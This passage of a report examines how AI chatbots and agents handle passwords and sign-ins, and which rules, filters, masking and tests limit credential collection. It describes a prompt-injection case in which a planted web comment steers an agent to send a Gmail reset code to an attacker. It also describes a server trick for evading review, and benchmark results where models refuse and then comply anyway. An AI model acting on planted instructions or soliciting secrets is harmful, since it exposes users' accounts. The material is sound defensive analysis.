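- get the user's consent before opening the page, and load nothing from it beforehand
- offer a clear way to decline
- open the page where neither the client nor the model can read what the user types

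The client should also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that imitate familiar letters with characters from other alphabets. Vercel points out that lookalike domains are still a risk because the user has to notice the difference. A password manager or a passkey would give better protection.

Neither protects against another attack described in the protocol, in which every page is genuine, the address is correct, and the victim reveals no password. The attacker asks the broadband company's server for calendar access, gets a real link, and sends it to another customer, who opens it and signs in to their own calendar. If the server doesn't check that the same person requested and opened the link, it stores the victim's calendar token under the attacker's account.

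To prevent this, the server has to check who opened the link. It can first send the browser to a page on its own site, compare the account signed in there with the account that made the request, and send the browser on to the calendar company only if the two match. The user can't make this comparison, so a warning from the client can't replace it.

### ChatGPT's sign-in form

AI companies face the same problem when an agent working for a customer reaches a website's sign-in page.

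ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, has a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. In July 2026 OpenAI told users to use the browser only for tasks on public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August.

According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT pauses at a sign-in page, and a separate review model checks the request and the place where the user's details would go for signs of phishing. The user can then look at the website's address, a preview of its sign-in form and the live site. If all seems well, the user enters a username and password in ChatGPT's own form, followed by a security code if the site requires one. The form sends these directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password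 and ChatGPT doesn't store them. OpenAI also tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

The review model is useful because it looks at the destination before the user types anything. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model misses a fake page or blocks a genuine one. The agents in *CredLeakBench* still submitted credentials to some fake sites after users asked them to check, so relying on the review alone would be unwise.

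Users now type their passwords into a form in ChatGPT and rely on OpenAI's display to tell them where the passwords will go. In the older ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has withdrawn, the user took control of the remote browser and signed in on the website's own page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says that ChatGPT took no screenshots while the user had control. The new form is probably easier to use on a phone, but people who get used to typing a bank password into ChatGPT may find it harder to recognise an imitation of the form.

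The remote browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, unless the user signs it out by clearing the website's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. It keeps working after the user closes the computer. Notebookcheck argues that this session is a bigger concern than the password, because a session cookie can give access to an account without the password or the second factor.

### What Anthropic and Google do

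Anthropic's Claude can sign in to websites through the password manager 1Password. MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) dates the launch to 16 July. When Claude reaches a sign-in page, it requests a login from 1Password instead of asking the user to type one. 1Password shows the user which login Claude has requested, and the user can approve the request with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, pick another login or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the feature is in beta for paying users of Claude's desktop app on macOS.

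After the user approves, Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the login details. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the page before Claude reads it again. Claude can see the login's title, username and saved websites. 1Password fills a login only on a page that matches those websites, as password managers normally do, but the user could have saved the wrong website.

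Google's Gemini can also sign in to websites through Google's own password manager. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the manager doesn't share passwords with Gemini. When Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, works in a remote browser instead of the user's own, it stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Spark could at first use Chrome logins only in the United States.

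| | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Claude with 1Password | Gemini in the user's Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the password reaches the website | The user types it into ChatGPT's form | 1Password fills it in | Google Password Manager signs in |
| What the user approves | Each new sign-in | Each request for a login | Automatic sign-in to a particular site, until the user removes it |
| What stays open afterwards | A session in the remote browser, until it expires or the user clears it | Any session the website keeps; the approval itself ends with the task | Any site where the user is signed in |

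Each of the three companies says the model in its own product doesn't receive the password. Outside researchers would need to test those claims, particularly when a sign-in fails halfway or a website displays the password on the page.

Gemini requires the least from the user, since one permission can cover later sign-ins to the same site. 1Password prompts the user every time, which gives them more control but also more prompts that they may approve without reading. ChatGPT keeps the session after signing in, so it prompts the user less often from then on.

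### What a signed-in agent can still do

An agent that never sees a password can still do harm with the account the password opened. 1Password lists this among the risks it accepts. Its guarantees cover how it stores and fills in a login, and Claude's safeguards have to cover what Claude does after that.

Access to one account can expose others, as with the agents that read companies' support inboxes. OpenAI's help page for the older ChatGPT agent describes a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant by checking a calendar and recent emails. The agent reads a web page where someone has planted a comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. The agent doesn't need the Gmail password because the user has already given it access to the mailbox.

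AI companies try to limit such damage by involving the user at important steps. OpenAI says ChatGPT asks for confirmation before making a booking or payment. Google says Gemini may ask the user to take over to complete a financial transaction, but that users are responsible for what Gemini does, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Claude in Chrome asks before it opens financial sites. In the side panel of Anthropic's Cowork, however, Claude by default screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. These safeguards depend at least partly on the model recognising which steps are important, and planted instructions may describe a harmful step as routine.

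The broadband company can set firmer limits because it controls the chatbot's tools. It can give the chatbot a tool for rescheduling visits but none for changing the customer's phone number or ordering a replacement SIM. If it wants to offer those services in the chat, its software can first require the customer to sign in again on the company's page, using a stronger method. NIST calls this step-up authentication. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary software outside the model check each action against fixed rules, and that a person approve transfers, deletions and other serious changes.

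Even with these limits, an attacker who plants instructions on the router advice page might still get the chatbot to move Thursday's visit without the customer's agreement. The request would pass the software's checks because the customer is signed in, the visit is valid and the new slot is open. To prevent this, the company could show the new time on a confirmation button and have its software, rather than the model, make sure the customer has pressed it before the visit is moved.

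## Rules, filters and warnings

A separate sign-in page can keep passwords out of the chat, but the company has to build it, and customers can still type their passwords into the chat box beside it. Other defences leave the chat as it is and try to stop the chatbot's request for a password or the customer's answer.

### Platform rules on credentials

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory shared by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A plugin can now contain an MCP server, skills or both. Developers may not "collect, solicit, or process" passwords, API keys, one-time codes, government identifiers, payment card data or protected health information. Because the ban includes soliciting, it covers a skill that tells the model to ask for a password, even if no tool has a password field. Developers must also collect only the minimum data and leave out "just in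 case" fields.

Businesses can run support chatbots on WhatsApp. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy*, updated on 23 September 2026, forbids them to ask for full-length card numbers, financial account numbers, ID card numbers or "other sensitive identifiers". They may still ask for the last four digits of a card. The policy doesn't mention passwords or one-time codes, which are secrets rather than identifiers. Meta would probably object to a chatbot that asked for them, but a developer who reads the list literally could think the policy allows it.

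Anthropic has a directory of connectors, mostly MCP servers, that users can link to Claude. The directory's policy limits connectors to the data they need for their function and requires OAuth for remote servers that need a sign-in. The policy doesn't explicitly ban asking for passwords. OAuth removes the usual reason to ask for one, but a tool could still have a password field for some other account.

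| | OpenAI's plugins | WhatsApp Business | Anthropic's connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Explicit ban | Not named | Not named, but sign-in must use OAuth |
| Checks before launch | Automated checks and a review with test cases | Approval of the templates that open a conversation | Automated scan; human tests for some connectors |
| Checks afterwards | Daily scans and user reports | User feedback and reported messages | Ongoing review |
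| Penalties | Removal | Warnings, then blocks of 1 to 30 days, then a ban; immediate removal for scams | Removal |

None of these rules covers the broadband company's chatbot on its own website, which is in no directory and doesn't run on WhatsApp.

### How a request gets past the rules

When a developer submits an MCP server, OpenAI's software imports the name, description and schema of every tool, so a reviewer could easily find a field called "portal_password". According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans the server daily after publication. New tools stay unavailable, and changed tools keep their old definitions, until they pass the automated checks. This closes part of the gap that SRLabs exploited in 2019, when it changed its voice apps after review.

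The tools still run on the developer's server. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* say that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them, and developers can change a tool's results without a new review if its schema stays the same. A server could therefore keep a harmless schema but return an error saying that the customer's password is missing. The model might then ask the customer for the password, and a scan that compares tool definitions would not detect the change.

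Anthropic's checks before launch are lighter. Anthropic scans each submitted connector automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. Reviewers test every tool only when Anthropic selects a connector for "Verified" status. Anthropic's *Connector verification* warns users that developers can change their tools at any time. Users can also add connectors that Anthropic has never reviewed. Anthropic says the most common problem is missing annotations, the labels that show whether a tool only reads data or can also change it. This problem accounts for 30% of rejections. Software can easily detect a missing label, but deciding whether a tool needs a particular field is harder.

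On WhatsApp, a business needs an approved template to start a conversation but not to reply within 24 hours of the customer's last message. Nearly all of a support chatbot's questions are such replies, so Meta doesn't approve them in advance. Meta relies partly on reported messages to find violations, and a customer who has just rescheduled an engineer's visit has no reason to report anything. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* sets out heavy penalties, but they apply only if someone notices the violation.

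Developers didn't always follow the written rules in OpenAI's older store of custom GPTs. Wu and colleagues found Actions there that collected passwords despite the ban. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) explains that OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but didn't review the policy's content. One developer had left in a placeholder address. *Do No Harm?* (2026) reports that only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs with Actions it examined had a policy users could open.

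Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 custom GPTs and report in *Towards Safer Chatbots* that 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The tests covered romance, cybersecurity and academic cheating, not credentials. Most violations came from the underlying models rather than the developers' settings, so a reviewer who read only the settings would have missed them.

### A ban in the system prompt

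An operator can write its own ban into the system prompt. Choi, Lee and colleagues tested how well chatbots obey such bans in *Compass* (2026). They invented eight organisations, including a carmaker, a bank and a telecom company, and wrote rules about what each one's chatbot could and couldn't discuss. The carmaker's chatbot, for example, could not discuss competitors. They sent the chatbots 5,920 requests. Some were plainly allowed or forbidden. Others were allowed but looked forbidden, or were forbidden but disguised, for instance as a hypothetical question.

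They also tried a filter outside the chatbot, a small, cheap model that screened each request first and blocked any that seemed to break the rules. The table shows the range across the five models tested both ways.

| Share of requests handled correctly | Rules in the system prompt | With the filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 98–100% | 93–95% |
| Allowed but looks forbidden | 80–97% | 35–38% |
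| Plainly forbidden | 13–40% | 97% |
| Forbidden but disguised | 3–20% | 54–61% |

A more strongly worded system prompt that told the model to refuse immediately made almost no difference. When the commercial models failed on disguised requests, they most often stated a refusal and then gave the forbidden answer. An intake chatbot with the same fault could remind a customer never to share a password and then ask for it.

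These results cover requests made by users, not by chatbots, and the models are more than a year old. The GPT-5 chatbot also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its score. Training can help. After Choi and colleagues trained a model on seven of the organisations, it correctly handled 60–62% of the disguised requests to the telecom company, up from none.

Newer models still have trouble with long sets of rules. Surge AI built HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark of 65 office tasks in which an agent must follow a company handbook while using email, spreadsheets and other tools. According to *HANDBOOK.md and the Policy Compliance Gap* (2026), the best of thirty configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. One missed criterion failed the whole trial, so a model would probably obey a single short rule about passwords far more often. Notes by Lex's *LLM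 agents do not reliably follow company policies* uses these results to argue that ordinary software outside the model should enforce the rules for consequential actions.

### Lists of forbidden fields

The easiest check of this kind runs before any customer opens the chat. The company lists the fields its chatbot may never collect, and its software blocks any tool whose schema contains one from being installed. The developer of the broadband tool would get an error about "portal_password" and have to find another design. The software can also reject tool calls that contain a forbidden field, but by then the customer has already typed the password.

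A list of blocked field names won't catch a password field called "access_phrase", or a general "notes" field where the model copies whatever the customer writes. It is safer to list the fields the chatbot may collect, such as the phone number, visit reference and new time, and have someone approve any addition. This takes more work, and a reviewer in a hurry may approve a field without thinking about it.

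Neither list controls what the model writes. If the model offers to log in to the portal and fix the date, which it has no tool to do, there is no field to check.

### A filter on the chatbot's questions

The company's software can check each message for requests like that before the customer sees it. The simplest version blocks any message that contains "password". It would block "You can reset your password in the app", which is the right answer to a common question, and it would miss "What do you type to get into your account?" A second language model could check each message's meaning instead, but this would cause a short delay because the model has to read the whole message before the customer sees any of it.

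Even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless messages if requests for credentials are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 asks for a credential, and the filter catches 97% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest, roughly as the filter in *Compass* did with plain requests. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 97 of the 100 requests and stop about 5,000 harmless messages. Only about 2% of the messages it stopped would be requests for credentials.

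The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and a filter that looks for a single kind of question might make fewer mistakes. The company can also reduce the harm from each mistake. If the software has the model rewrite a suspect message instead of ending the chat, a customer who needs help with a password reset still gets it, a few seconds later.

### Masking what customers type

Customers may type a secret even if nobody asks for it. Masking software looks for secrets in each message and replaces them with labels, such as "[CARD NUMBER]", before the message reaches the model. It must also do this before the operator saves the transcript, or the log will still contain the secret.

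Some secrets are easy to recognise. Card numbers include a check digit that software can verify, and many API keys start with a known prefix. Passwords and sign-in codes are harder to recognise, because a password can be any string and a six-digit code looks like a six-digit case number. The software could mask whatever the customer writes after a request for a password, but then it would also hide replies like "I've forgotten it, can someone call me?" Masking also makes a tool fail if the tool requires the password.

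Personal details are a more promising target, because a model can often answer well without them. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much they could hide from a model before its answers got worse. They used 315 real chatbot messages, each with at least three kinds of personal detail, and 218 medical and legal exam questions. They could keep each detail, replace it with something vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for New York), or remove it and leave a placeholder.

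Their software started with the most heavily masked version of a message and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough. For the real messages, the software put the original details back into the answer before another model judged its quality. A chatbot could work the same way, writing "Dear [NAME1]" and leaving the company's software to fill in the name.

| Personal details in the real messages | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
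|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Zhou and colleagues then had two other models try to guess the hidden details from the remaining text. The models recovered 3–8% of the removed details and 6–15% of the vaguer ones, depending on the source of the messages.

The search is too slow for a live chat because it runs the model again for each version of a message. A practical system would have to predict which details the model needs, and the nine models in the study predicted this badly. They usually shared more than necessary, often because they made a detail vaguer when they could have removed it.

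The study covered details that users had volunteered, not questions from a chatbot, and it didn't test passwords. It still gives operators a reason not to let a model decide what to collect, because a model that can't identify which details in a message are needed may be no better at choosing what to ask a customer for.

### Test conversations before launch

An operator can also look for bad questions by running practice conversations. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires at least five test cases in which a plugin should do what the user asks and three in which it shouldn't. The sample refusals that OpenAI publishes involve transferring money, deleting all of a user's notes and opening someone else's workspace. In each of them the user asks for something improper. An intake chatbot also needs tests in which the customer's request is fine but the chatbot's reply might not be. The broadband company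 could try:

- a customer who doesn't know which phone number is on the account
- a lookup tool that returns an error about a missing password
- a customer who complains that the portal won't accept the new date
- a customer who volunteers a password in the first message

The company should run each test many times, since a model may word its reply differently on each run. If a chatbot asks for a password in one conversation out of 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 test conversations will include no such request. With 300 conversations, the chance falls to about 5%. A new model, system prompt or tool can change the result, so the company has to repeat the tests after each update.

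Operators should also test their rules together. The broadband chatbot might be told to verify every customer, to avoid transferring anyone to staff, and never to ask for a password. It could easily follow any one of these rules alone, but when a customer can't give a phone number, it may have to break one of them, and testing only the password rule wouldn't show which. The chatbot's answers in these tests also need careful checking. The audits in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) suggest that even strong annotators find it difficult to judge a chatbot's responses when several policies apply at once.

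### What the GDPR requires

Companies largely choose their own platform rules and filters, but data-protection law also limits what a chatbot may collect. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets out the principle of data minimisation. As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, the article limits processing to the data necessary for a specified purpose. A password linked to a customer's account counts as personal data, so the principle covers it.

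The GDPR requires the operator to justify each piece of data by its purpose, rather than listing forbidden questions as OpenAI does. To move an engineer's visit, the broadband company needs to know which visit and when, and to have some assurance that the customer has a right to move it. A date of birth could be necessary for that check. The portal password is much harder to defend, because the customer could sign in on the company's own page instead of giving the password in the chat. A passport scan would be excessive here, though a bank might need one to open an account.

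Article 25 of the regulation requires systems to process only necessary data by default, so an operator can't collect extra fields and leave it to customers to object. The operator must also be able to show that it complies, and a list of approved fields with a reason for each would help. The rules on security and retention apply to the transcript, including any secrets that customers typed without being asked.

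It is harder to judge whether a chatbot needs a piece of information when the task is vague. "Sort out my broadband account" could justify almost any question if the company treats the customer's words as the purpose. A company that limits the chatbot to a few defined tasks, such as moving visits and explaining bills, can decide in advance what information each task requires.

### Advice to customers

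People who run fake support chats won't follow platform rules or data-protection law, so customers also need to protect themselves. The simplest rule is never to type a password, PIN, one-time code or API key into a chat, whoever seems to be asking. Customers who need to sign in can open the company's app or type its web address themselves. Anyone who has already typed a password into a chat should change it everywhere they use it and sign out other devices. Anyone who has given away a one-time code or card details should call the bank or company straight away, using a number from a card or bill.

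Customers can follow the rule without judging whether a chatbot is honest, which is often impossible from the conversation. But when a real company insists on a code in the chat, a customer who follows the rule may have to phone or go without help. WhatsApp's rules reduce this problem by requiring businesses that use automated replies to offer another way to get help, such as a phone number, an email address or a member of staff.

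In the phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, fewer people gave away a password after a general reminder, but some still did after the strongest warning. The experiment did not test permanent notices or warnings triggered by what a customer types. A permanent notice above a chat box might do less, since people stop noticing messages they see every day. It might work better to show a warning only when the customer has typed something that looks like a secret, before the message is sent.

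A stronger objection is that such advice shifts responsibility to the people least able to handle it. OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells customers not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs in ChatGPT, and describes them as "solely responsible" for keeping card data out. Bank of America's warning about AI agents was similar. Customers have to remember the rule in every chat, even when they are ill, worried or locked out of an account, while a company can protect all of them by removing a password field once.

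The objection is right about honest companies, which control what their chatbots ask. But customers talking to a fraudster's copy may have to protect themselves. Companies can make the rule easier to follow by promising never to ask for a password or code in a chat, so that any such request is a sign of fraud. The broadband company would have to delete "portal_password" from its tool before making that promise.
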